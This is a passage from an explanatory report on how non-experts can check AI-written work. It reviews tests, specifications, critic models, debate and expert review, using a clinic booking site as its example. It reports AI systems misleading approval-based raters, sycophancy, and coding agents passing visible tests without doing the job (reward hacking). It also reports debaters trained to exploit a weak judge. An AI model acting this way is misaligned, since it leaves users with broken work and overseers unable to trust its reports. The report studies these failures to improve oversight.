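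The researchers put the habit into the model themselves, so the word "tampering" does not imply that the model was pursuing a plan. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether ordinary training produces such strong links between quality and an unwanted bias. Someone who can influence the training data might also create such a link deliberately.

### How large the effect might be

Few dispute that training on approval can reward models for misleading people. Chandna and colleagues accept this in theory and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They are more doubtful that it happens in the usual form of RLHF, which relies on paid annotators. Annotators can have instructions, training and time to check, while a user who taps a thumbs-up may have none of these. But an annotator without the relevant expertise can miss the same hidden flaws as the user.

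None of this evidence gives a reliable figure for the assistants people use now. The increases of about 24 points in false approvals on the reading task occurred when the model could seldom have found the answer. The 18-point increase on the programming task is more credible, but it applies to one small model that earned its reward by passing two simple tests, and only ten students judged the programs. OpenAI did not publish measurements of how much more sycophantic its April update was.

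A higher false approval rate does not necessarily leave users worse off, because training may also make the model right more often. Suppose a model is right half the time, and users approve 80% of its right answers and 47% of its wrong ones. An approved answer is then right 63% of the time. If training raises the false approval rate to 70% without improving accuracy, that share falls to 53%. If accuracy also rises to 72%, an approved answer is right 75% of the time.

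That last case combines a false approval rate from the original reading experiment with the accuracy from the critics' rerun, and no single model has shown both. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. For the physiotherapist, a site with fewer faults could still be worse if a remaining fault exposes her patients' records and she has become more confident that the site is safe.

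## Turning hidden qualities into tests and checks

The physiotherapist cannot tell whether her booking site is secure, but she can easily say whether Anna should be able to open Ben's notes, and a computer can test whether Anna can. Most remedies for hidden qualities divide the work this way. The user or an expert decides what should happen in a particular case, and a machine checks what does happen. The user no longer has to judge the whole draft at a glance, but the checks cover only the cases somebody thought of.

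### Confirming examples

The simplest check is an example of what a program should do with a given input. People often struggle to think of useful examples themselves, so Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had a language model propose them. Their system, TiCoder, works as follows:

1. The user describes a small program in a sentence.
2. The model writes many versions of the program and many possible examples.
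3. TiCoder runs every version on every example.
4. It shows the user the example that divides the versions most evenly and asks whether the result is right.
5. It discards the versions that contradict her answer, and may then ask about another example.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates this with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The TiCoder system asks the user whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. She says no, so the system learns that she doesn't want repeats, although her request didn't mention them.

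TiCoder scores an example by dividing the smaller group of versions by the larger. If ten versions split five to five, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If they split nine to one, the score is 0.11. If all ten behave the same way, the score is 0, because the answer could not help choose between them.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers, who had to pick the correct program, if there was one, from five suggestions. The programmers got this right 40% of the time when they saw only the programs, and 84% of the time when they first confirmed or rejected two examples. They also found the task less demanding with the examples, and it took them no longer.

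In a third version, participants had to supply the result themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without examples. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply one wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. When someone gives a wrong answer, the system throws out every correct version.

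TiCoder's more serious weakness is that it is likely to miss a hidden flaw shared by all the model's drafts, though it is good at finding points on which they disagree. If every version of the booking site leaves out the check on patients' records, they all respond the same way when Anna asks for Ben's notes. That example scores 0, so the physiotherapist is unlikely to see it.

### Watching a program run

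Another approach is to make the program's behaviour easier to see. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor that shows, next to each line of code, the values the program is handling at that point. The display updates as soon as the user edits the code or previews another suggestion. Without this display, a programmer has to add instructions to print the values, then run the program and match the output to the code.

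The researchers gave 17 people with programming experience two tasks, each with five AI suggestions. Eight participants had the live display and nine did not. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text and, if there was a tie, return the alphabetically first pair. None of the suggestions handled ties correctly. Five of the eight people with the display noticed the problem because they saw two pairs with the same count. Three of those without it submitted a wrong program without realising. One of these three had relied on a code comment that wrongly described the program as resolving ties alphabetically.

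Across both tasks, all six failures to judge the suggestions properly occurred in the group without the display, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.206). Ferdowsi and colleagues also note that the method needs a small, self-contained program and an input that exposes the fault. They supplied such an input, a text that contained a tie.

On the booking site, a live display would show the physiotherapist that she had asked for record 1041 and that the database had returned record 1041. Both values are correct. She would learn about the missing check only if the display ran on a request from the wrong patient, and even then she might need someone to tell her that the site should have refused the request.

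### A privacy test for the booking site

"Patients' records are private" is too vague for a machine to check. Suppose a developer helps the physiotherapist turn it into four cases. They create two test patients, Anna and Ben, and put the words "blue heron" in Ben's notes so that a program can recognise them:

```
1. Anna opens her own record.         She sees her notes.
2. Anna opens Ben's record.           She does not see "blue heron".
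3. A stranger opens Ben's record.     They do not see "blue heron".
4. The therapist opens Ben's record.  She sees "blue heron".
```

The physiotherapist can read these lines and say whether she agrees with them. The code behind the second one is short:

```
test('Anna cannot read the notes in record 1042', async () => {
  const anna = await logInAs('anna')
  const page = await anna.get('/records/1042')
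  expect(page.text).not.toContain('blue heron')
})
```

It logs in as Anna, requests Ben's record and looks for his words on the page that comes back. On the draft with no access check, the four cases give this result:

```
1. PASS
2. FAIL
3. FAIL
4. PASS
```

She now has a critique she could not have produced by looking at the site: "Anna and strangers can read Ben's notes." The agent adds the missing check, and all four cases pass. If she has the test rerun after every revision, it will also catch the careless repair for the receptionist, which let every logged-in patient open every record.

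But the site also has a page for printing a record:

```
app.get('/records/:id/print', async (req, res) => {
  const record = await db.findRecord(req.params.id)
  res.render('print', { record })
})
```

The print page doesn't check who is requesting it, so Anna can read Ben's notes by adding "/print" to the address. The four cases still pass because none requests that page. A broader test would find it by logging in as Anna, requesting every address the site answers, and searching each reply for "blue heron".

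Even the broader test would pass on a site whose login accepts any password, a flaw Deng and colleagues found in one of the live applications they audited. Anna could log in as Ben and read his notes, but the test doesn't cover this because it always logs in as Anna. Each test checks only part of what makes the records private, and the physiotherapist may not realize this when she sees every test pass.

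### What a scanner can recognise

A security scanner needs less from the user. Given the code or the address of a running site, it checks for patterns known to be dangerous and returns a list of warnings. It can flag a database command built from text that a visitor typed, because that is risky on almost any site.

A missing access check is harder for a scanner to detect. The line that fetches a record by its number would be fine on a site that listed yoga classes, where anyone may read every entry. Whether it is a flaw depends on what the records contain and who should see them, which the scanner may be unable to determine. In the revision experiments by Chen and colleagues, a scanner failed to report some removed protections. A scan can also produce false alarms, and a physiotherapist who receives 40 warnings can't judge which are real. She can give them to the agent to fix, but an empty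 list afterwards only means that the scanner no longer detects a problem.

### Testing the test

A test can pass because the site is right or because the test is faulty. If record 1042 belongs to someone other than Ben, the second case will pass on any site. The physiotherapist would not see this mistake because she reads the sentences, not the code behind them.

She can guard against it by having the test run on a draft known to be wrong. A privacy test is useless if it also passes on a version of the site without the access check. This precaution matters when the agent writes its own tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that projects accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests may still show that the program produces the right results, but not that it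 became faster. Of 30 accepted changes that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the promised gain and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

An agent that can see a test may write code that passes it without doing the job. *SpecBench* (2026) measured this with two sets of tests for each project. Agents could see the first set, which tested each feature separately, but not the second, which combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

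*SpecBench* treats the gap as a measure of "reward hacking", or passing the tests without achieving the user's goal. Some of it may come from ordinary mistakes, since features are harder to get right in combination than alone. Either way, the user may get a booking site that handles cancellations correctly and keeps a correct waiting list, but never offers the cancelled slot to the person who is waiting.

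Hiding some tests from the agent therefore gives a better picture of its work. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another study of agents that cheat on tests, no solution that cheated outright on a clearly worded problem passed both the visible and the hidden tests. But some solutions may have failed the hidden tests only because the visible ones had not covered the required behaviour, so failure did not prove cheating. The physiotherapist could likewise show the agent three of her four cases and run the last one herself, or ask someone else to.

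### Passing the tests and being good enough

Tests that experienced programmers write for their own projects also miss problems. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then checked its code with the project developers' own tests, which the agent had not seen. The code passed in 38% of attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none was ready for the project to accept.

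Four of those 15 solutions passed all the tests. One of the four still got the main function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that passed, whereas the original developers needed 1.3 hours per task across the whole set. These findings are only rough indications because just four solutions passed.

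METR (2026) followed this with a larger comparison based on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with automated tests. Four maintainers of the projects involved reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told who or what had written them. Most of the solutions had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the problem.

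Maintainers' decisions also vary, and they approved only 68% of the human solutions they reviewed, all of which the projects had accepted. METR therefore expressed the AI's approval rate as a share of that figure, and it was still 24 percentage points lower on average than the AI's score on the automated tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models. METR also gave the agents only one attempt and does not rule out that they could have met the maintainers' standards after feedback.

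In the draft-and-critique loop, a maintainer can write "this breaks the search function" or "follow our naming rules", and the agent may well fix it. The physiotherapist has no naming rules and may never care about many of the faults that led to rejection. She would care about a broken function or a problem left unsolved, but she is less able than a maintainer to find it.

### Written specifications and proofs

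A test tries particular cases, while a formal specification states a machine-checkable rule that can apply to every case. Lahiri describes options ranging from single examples, to rules that the program checks as it runs, to rules that a computer can prove.

For the booking site, the rule might be that the site shows a record only to the therapist or the patient concerned. The site could check this before sending each page, and stop if the page would break the rule. That would also protect the print page, provided that every page goes through the check. A proof would establish before launch that no combination of patient and record can break the rule. In a practice with 400 patients, it would cover all 159,600 forbidden combinations without anyone having to try them.

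It is hard to know whether the rule captures what the user means. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements shared by two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result. An automatic method found the gap by changing correct outputs into wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

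The privacy rule has the same gap, since a site that shows no records to anyone would satisfy it. The physiotherapist would notice that fault the first time she tried to open a record. The opposite rule, "The therapist and the patient can see the patient's record", is more dangerous because a user would naturally ask for it, and a site that shows every record to everybody would satisfy it. She needs both rules, but she is likely to forget the privacy rule, and she cannot see when it is missing.

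AI can write specifications, but someone then has to check them. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls this relocating the trust problem. It proposes that a model write the specification independently in two formal languages, and that the user accept it only if a program can prove the two versions equivalent. This should catch many translation errors, but it can't catch omissions from the original request. Two faithful translations of "patients can see their records" will agree, and both will omit the rule that patients can't see other people's records.

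There is little evidence on whether users can judge AI-written specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students with at least three years' programming experience and training in the specification language rated the paper's AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. The AI's specifications may have been as good, or the students may have missed some of the differences. The study did not test whether they could spot a wrong specification. The students also knew far more than the physiotherapist, who could not read the notation and would have to rely on a translation into ordinary language.

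### Standards taken from experts

Many hidden qualities cannot be tested with an exact rule. For example, no short program can decide whether a privacy notice rests on good sources or whether an article treats a political dispute fairly. An expert can judge these qualities, and part of that expertise can be written down as a checklist for other people or an AI model to apply.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn hidden qualities of AI answers about the news into checks. The researchers interviewed senior experts about real AI outputs, asking what the experts noticed and why it mattered. A smaller group turned the interviews into written standards with rating scales. Two other experts then applied the standards independently to the same material, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Finally, the researchers built an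 AI grader and adjusted it until its ratings matched the experts' as closely as possible.

One grader sorted each source that an answer cited into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and marked outlets under state control. A formula combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 100. On sources not used to adjust the grader, the two experts agreed well on the type (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and moderately on state control (0.69).

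To test whether expert guidance was necessary, the researchers also asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own graders from a minimal task description. The agents saw examples but no expert ratings.

| Compared with the experts' ratings | Claude Code with expert standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
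| Detection of bad sources (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in the score for a whole answer | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Without guidance, Claude Code was hardly better than chance at identifying the sources the experts considered bad. A user who just asks a capable model to "check whether the sources are good" may therefore get a confident answer based on a different standard from an expert's.

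However, the design of the comparison favours the expert-guided grader. Sources counted as "bad" if they fell into certain categories the experts had defined, such as commercial content, and nobody had told the other two graders about these categories. Those two graders also had only one round of revision, whereas the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the guided grader against expert ratings. The results show that a model may not guess a group of experts' standards from a brief description, but they can't show that those standards are right. All the authors are affiliated with Forum AI, and the paper argues for the kind of independent evaluation it describes.

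Even with guidance, the grader's rankings of whole answers matched the experts' only loosely (0.37). A second grader, for political neutrality, matched the experts fairly well, but Goldfarb and colleagues had not yet validated one for factual accuracy. Accuracy is harder to grade because the grader has to extract and verify each claim, and it is also the quality lay readers most often need help with. The standards apply only to news, so another field would need its own experts and checklist.

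A checklist for a person can be much simpler. For the privacy notice with the exact retention period, a lawyer might write: "Open the official guidance that the notice cites. Does it give the same number of years?" The physiotherapist can answer this, and she would notice a wrong number or an invented source. She still would not know whether the guidance applies to a practice like hers, unless the lawyer added a question about that. A web developer could tell every small practice to log in as one test patient and try to open another's record. The developer has to think of this test only once, and thousands of people who cannot program can then run it.

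### Someone has to think of the question

All these methods require a person or an earlier piece of work to identify the quality first. Tests based only on the owners' requests would probably have missed most of the unstated security rules in Deng and colleagues' audit.

The agent could ask the user about such rules, but the wording of the question matters. In *Turning Intent into Specifications*, Wang, Han and colleagues studied agents that question simulated users before writing a software plan. They warn that users may lack the knowledge to answer. A user asked about a technical process for testing and releasing code might reply, "I don't think I use any of those things," and the agent would have used up a question and learned very little. Some agents asked as many questions as the researchers allowed, but the extra questions helped little and sometimes made the plan worse.

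Their own agent, Buddy, asks about choices that a user can understand. For a personal website, it might ask whether the site should be open to everyone, open with contact details hidden, password-protected, or limited to invited visitors. The physiotherapist could immediately answer a similar question about patients' records. But Buddy raises only choices connected to something in the user's proposal, which keeps the project from growing. If the physiotherapist asked for "a site where patients can book appointments" and did not mention notes, Buddy might never ask who may read them.

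She can agree with some requirements but not test for them herself. She would certainly agree that nobody should be able to forge a login, but no test she could follow would reveal an unsafe source of random numbers. She can ask for a tool that looks for one and see whether it reports a problem, but she has to trust that the tool looked for the right thing.

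## Borrowing judgement from AI critics and human experts

Suppose the physiotherapist gives her site's code to a second AI system and asks what is wrong with it. It replies:

1. Any logged-in patient can read other patients' notes by changing the number in the address.
2. The site stores passwords with an outdated method.
3. The calendar uses an old version of a code library.

She could not have written any of these comments, but she can confirm the first in about a minute by logging in as a test patient and changing the number. She only has to assess flaws that a second judge has pointed out, rather than find them herself. The other two comments are harder to assess because she can't see how the site stores passwords and doesn't know whether an old library is dangerous. She also can't tell from the list whether the critic missed any flaws.

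### Critic models

A critic model is an AI model that points out flaws in another model's output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) showed early on that such critiques help people find flaws. Evaluators looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles, with or without eight AI-written critiques beside them. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, evaluators found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the AI's help. The summary writers judged 73% of the unaided evaluators' critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the help did not noticeably increase the share of invalid critiques.

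Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They could also check a critique against the original text, which the physiotherapist can't do with code. The model's critiques helped even when the work was its own, as people found fault with 54% of its summaries unaided and 78% when they saw its critiques. However, Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise some flawed answers but not name the flaw.

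In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics on code instead of summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs, then had other contractors and a critic based on GPT-4 review the programs. The contractors reviewing the code typically had five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. The critic still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did.

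On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's reviews to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. When contractors who started from the critic's comments were compared with contractors working alone, raters preferred the assisted reviews 60% of the time. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than unaided contractors did.

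One of the published examples uses the folder task from Perry and colleagues' experiment. ChatGPT's program relied on the same faulty check as Codex's, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir-private". The critic spotted this kind of mistake, but in the same review it warned that opening a file only for reading could create "unintended vulnerabilities", which McAleese and colleagues acknowledge was overstated. A programmer could keep the first comment and delete the second, but the physiotherapist would see two equally confident warnings.

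A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. If she passes the whole list to her coding agent, the agent may change code that was correct, and each extra revision could remove a protection.

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Contractors who gave flawless-rated answers a second review without a critique did so in only 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that a critic can direct attention to answers that an earlier reviewer was wrong to approve, although most of the answers it flagged did not receive a much lower rating.

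The critic did not significantly help contractors on hard competition problems, where they had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct without running either. The researchers had generated many programs to find a correct one for each problem but gave the critic only one attempt, and they suspect that this imbalance explains the result. A critic may therefore be least useful on the hard problems where the user most needs it, unless it also gets more attempts.

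Tests with newer models are weaker evidence of how much critics help people. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems criticised the answers of a model that solved 71.7%. The stronger model then revised its answers and solved 75%, or two more problems in 60. A critic evidently doesn't have to be better than the model it criticises. But the stronger model decided what to do with the critiques, so no person had to judge them.

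*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to rule out chance, but the paper raises the concern that a shared critique can anchor its readers. If the physiotherapist shows one AI review to three friends and they all agree with it, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

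### Two models arguing

A single critic can be wrong, and the user may have nobody to contradict it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a procedure called debate, in which a second model has a reason to do so:

1. Two equally capable models receive opposing answers to a question.
2. Each argues for its answer and replies to the other over several rounds.
3. A judge, who knows less than they do, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
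4. If developers use the procedure for training, the winner receives the reward.

Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so honest arguments will tend to win debates. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early success. Only the debaters had read the story that the questions were about. After a debate, human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine, so judges received evidence they could understand.

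Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy, but it consistently beat judges answering on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. This is a problem for the physiotherapist, who has all the code but lacks the knowledge to read it.

Newer studies have tested people on questions where the debaters' advantage was that they knew more about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Each human judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate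 about them of up to 600 words, and chose again.

| Judges and subject | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with mainstream views, COVID-19 | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| People with mainstream views, COVID-19 | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Non-experts, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Non-experts, science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

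The adviser in Carro and colleagues' study argued for the false statement in half of the sessions, so the comparison is harsher than asking an ordinary assistant that is trying to be right. The gain from debate is also less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate, which is worse than guessing, and about half had started with a false belief about the topic. If the debates had only made them unsure enough to guess again, accuracy would have risen towards 50%. It rose further, to 53 of 92, but that is not clearly better than guessing.

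Combining judgements helped more. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. Confident judgements were also more accurate. Among people who had read a debate, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

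Replacing the human judge with an AI gave mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. A user who asks another model to judge because she can't follow the argument may therefore gain nothing.

Style can also influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. Across the four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side,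 and those who did sided with it less often than the others (48% against 63%).

The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Judges were right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could be due to some stories being harder than others.

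More encouragingly, Liu and colleagues found that people whose stated reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that telling people to look at evidence would help, since better judges may do so anyway, but it is consistent with the earlier success with quotations.

### When debate cannot settle the question

Suppose two models debate whether the booking site is safe. One claims that attackers can predict its login tokens because they come from an ordinary random number generator. The other replies that the code library takes its numbers from the operating system, which makes them unpredictable. The debate has narrowed to a single technical question, but the physiotherapist can't answer it, so she will probably choose the explanation that sounds better. If the dispute is about record 1042, however, one model can tell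 her to open it, and she can see for herself which model is right.

Debate also cannot reveal a flaw that neither model recognises. If both models think the access checks are complete, the one assigned to criticise the site will criticise something else. The experiments avoid this problem by giving one of the debaters the right answer, but a user who watches two models argue cannot be sure that either has it.

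More capable models may not remove these limits, because the models they have to check improve too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared methods of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method did worse as the system became stronger. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters to win with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

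### Better-sounding judgements

Even without an opponent, AI help can make a person's judgement sound more expert without making it more accurate. In *Diptych*, Zhong, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 12 musicians to compare two tracks, as producers often do with a track they are working on and a finished recording. The musicians first wrote down the differences they heard. They then used a system that measured features such as loudness and tempo and described the differences in words, and they reviewed what they had written. Expert listeners judged the claims without knowing which were made before the AI's help and which after.

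After using the system, the musicians often gave longer judgements with more technical terms. But of the 38 judgements that the researchers could match, two experts fully supported 24 before and 23 after. The musicians became more confident in 15 of the 35 judgements with complete ratings, and only seven of those 15 had full expert support both times.

The system did help in another way. Seven musicians added a total of ten differences they hadn't noted at first, and both experts at least partly supported nine of them. All 12 musicians said they had a clearer idea of what to check, try or leave alone. But the study had no group that listened again without the system, so it can't show how many of the new differences came from the system rather than from a second listen.

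Participants especially valued the markers that showed where to listen. The written interpretations sometimes went beyond what the system had measured, and in one case the system reported a vocal part in instrumental music. A marker can be useful even if the interpretation is wrong, because it shows the user where to listen for herself. For the booking site, the equivalent would be "open this address while logged in as Anna", which would help the physiotherapist more than a paragraph on access control. If she learned only the vocabulary, she could send her agent a critique full of correct terms and still misunderstand the fault.

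### What experts miss

The physiotherapist could pay someone who knows the subject. Experts can often judge what she cannot, but they also make mistakes, including when they check an AI's work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated the videos on their own. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points off on a five-point scale.

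The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted scores. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right. They noticed larger errors more often, clearly disagreeing with 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These rates measure how well the experts noticed false AI scores, not how well they noticed mistakes in the videos.

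At such rates, if 20 of 100 AI scores were wrong, an expert would object to about nine of the wrong scores and eight of the right ones, so only about half of the objections would be justified. About 13% of the scores the expert accepted would still be wrong, down from 20%. An expert's approval therefore gives a client useful evidence that a score is right, but it does not come close to ruling out an error.

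Seeing the AI's scores made the experts' ratings somewhat more accurate. On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set the correct ratings had read the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own unaided ratings. The study also had no comparison group that rated the videos twice without AI.

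One video about meiosis, a type of cell division, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If each expert had a 44% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, all 12 would miss it only about once in 1,000 times. They probably shared a gap in their knowledge, and one of them said as much. Asking more experts like them would not have helped, but a biologist or a good AI critic might have.

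*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining human and AI judgement helps only if their errors differ and there is a way to exploit the difference. The meiosis video meets the first condition, but meeting the second requires someone who can tell that the AI is right this time, for instance by looking up the phase in a textbook.

### How buyers of repairs protect themselves

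Long before AI, car owners and patients relied on experts they couldn't check. In their 2006 survey of credence goods, Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe how a garage can cheat such a customer by doing more work than the car needs, doing less, or charging for work it never did. They then ask which institutions remove the reasons to cheat.

Under liability, the garage has to solve the customer's problem or face a penalty, which prevents it from doing too little. Verifiability means the customer can see which repair she received, for example because the garage hands back the worn part. This prevents the garage from charging for a repair it didn't do, but she still doesn't know whether the car needed the repair she received.

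Prices can remove the garage's remaining incentives to cheat. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage £40 and a major one £100. If the customer can verify the repair and pays £70 for a minor one or £130 for a major one, the garage earns £30 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If it charged £160 for the major repair, it would earn more by recommending it too often. If she can't verify the repair but the garage is liable, a flat price of £110 works, because the garage can't charge more by exaggerating the fault and still has to carry out the major repair when the car needs it.

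In the theory, either liability or verifiability is enough under certain conditions, such as customers being alike and staying with the garage that made the diagnosis. But in their 2011 experiment with laboratory markets, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found that liability made a large difference and verifiability at best a small one.

A customer who can leave after the diagnosis can also get a second opinion. This makes it riskier for the first garage to exaggerate, but she has to pay for another diagnosis. Or she can have one expert diagnose and another repair, as when a doctor prescribes a medicine and a pharmacist sells it, so the doctor earns nothing extra by prescribing more. Separating the two jobs is wasteful when they are easier to do together. For example, a mechanic who has opened an engine to find the fault can often fix it straight away.

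### When the same model writes, reviews and explains

Liability depends on somebody discovering the harm, so it could cover double bookings but not records left open if nobody reports them. A coding agent can't pay damages. The company behind it or a developer she hired could, but only if a contract or the law makes them responsible.

Verifiability applies only partly in her case. She can see a new login page, much as a customer can see a new part under the bonnet, but she needs something like the privacy test with Anna and Ben to check the records.

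AI changes the economics of feedback most for second opinions. Another garage may charge for an hour's work, while another model can review a small site in minutes. The value of that review depends on whether the second model makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that the coding agent omits the access check in 20% of sites and the reviewer overlooks a missing check 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the flaw gets past both in 6% of sites. If whatever led the agent to omit the check also leads the reviewer to overlook the omission in 90% of those sites, the flaw gets past both in 18% of all sites, and the review catches only one in ten omissions.

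McAleese and colleagues point out that the bugs people insert differ from those models make naturally. A critic's success on inserted bugs may therefore be a poor guide to how well it finds a model's own bugs, because a reviewer needs to be good at finding the kinds of flaws that the draft's author tends to leave.

Carro and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that variety helps panels of AI judges. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after discussing a debate (50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance), while panels drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The researchers instructed the judges to hold true or false beliefs. They also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personalities, so the variety of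 models may not explain the whole improvement.

Starting a new chat with the same model gives weaker separation, because the reviewer no longer sees the earlier conversation but has the same training. Suppose the model wrongly treats the address of a patient's record as impossible to guess. It leaves out the access check, approves the code when asked to review it in a new chat, and then assures the physiotherapist that every patient has a private link. Each repetition of the mistake sounds to her like confirmation.

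*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a related arrangement in which two groups read long answers by GPT-4 and could research them online, but only one group also received GPT-4's guidance on evaluating its claims. Across this and a second experiment, the extra help gave people no overall advantage. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's advice on checking its own work will help.

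A user can reduce the overlap between the author model's errors and the reviewer's by choosing a reviewer from a different developer and giving it the code and requirements without the author's reassuring summary. She can't remove the overlap entirely, because models from different companies may have learned the same bad habits from similar text. She also has little idea how large it is, and she can't find out from a review that finds no problems.

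### Cost, remaining judgement and trust

| Source of help | Cost | What the user must still judge | What she must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in a new chat | Minutes | Whether each reported flaw is real | One model, twice |
| A different model | Minutes | Whether each reported flaw is real | That the two models miss different things |
| A debate between models | Minutes, plus careful reading | Which side has the better evidence | That one side has noticed the problem |
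| A developer's review | Hours of paid work | Whether this developer is competent | The developer's knowledge and attention |
| A developer who accepts liability | A higher fee | What the contract covers | That someone will discover the harm, and that the developer can pay |

Hiring a developer costs the physiotherapist more than the other options, but she then has to judge a person instead of code, which may be easier. She can ask for references or find out whether the developer has built sites for other clinics. However, a good reference may come from a client who never discovered a flaw.

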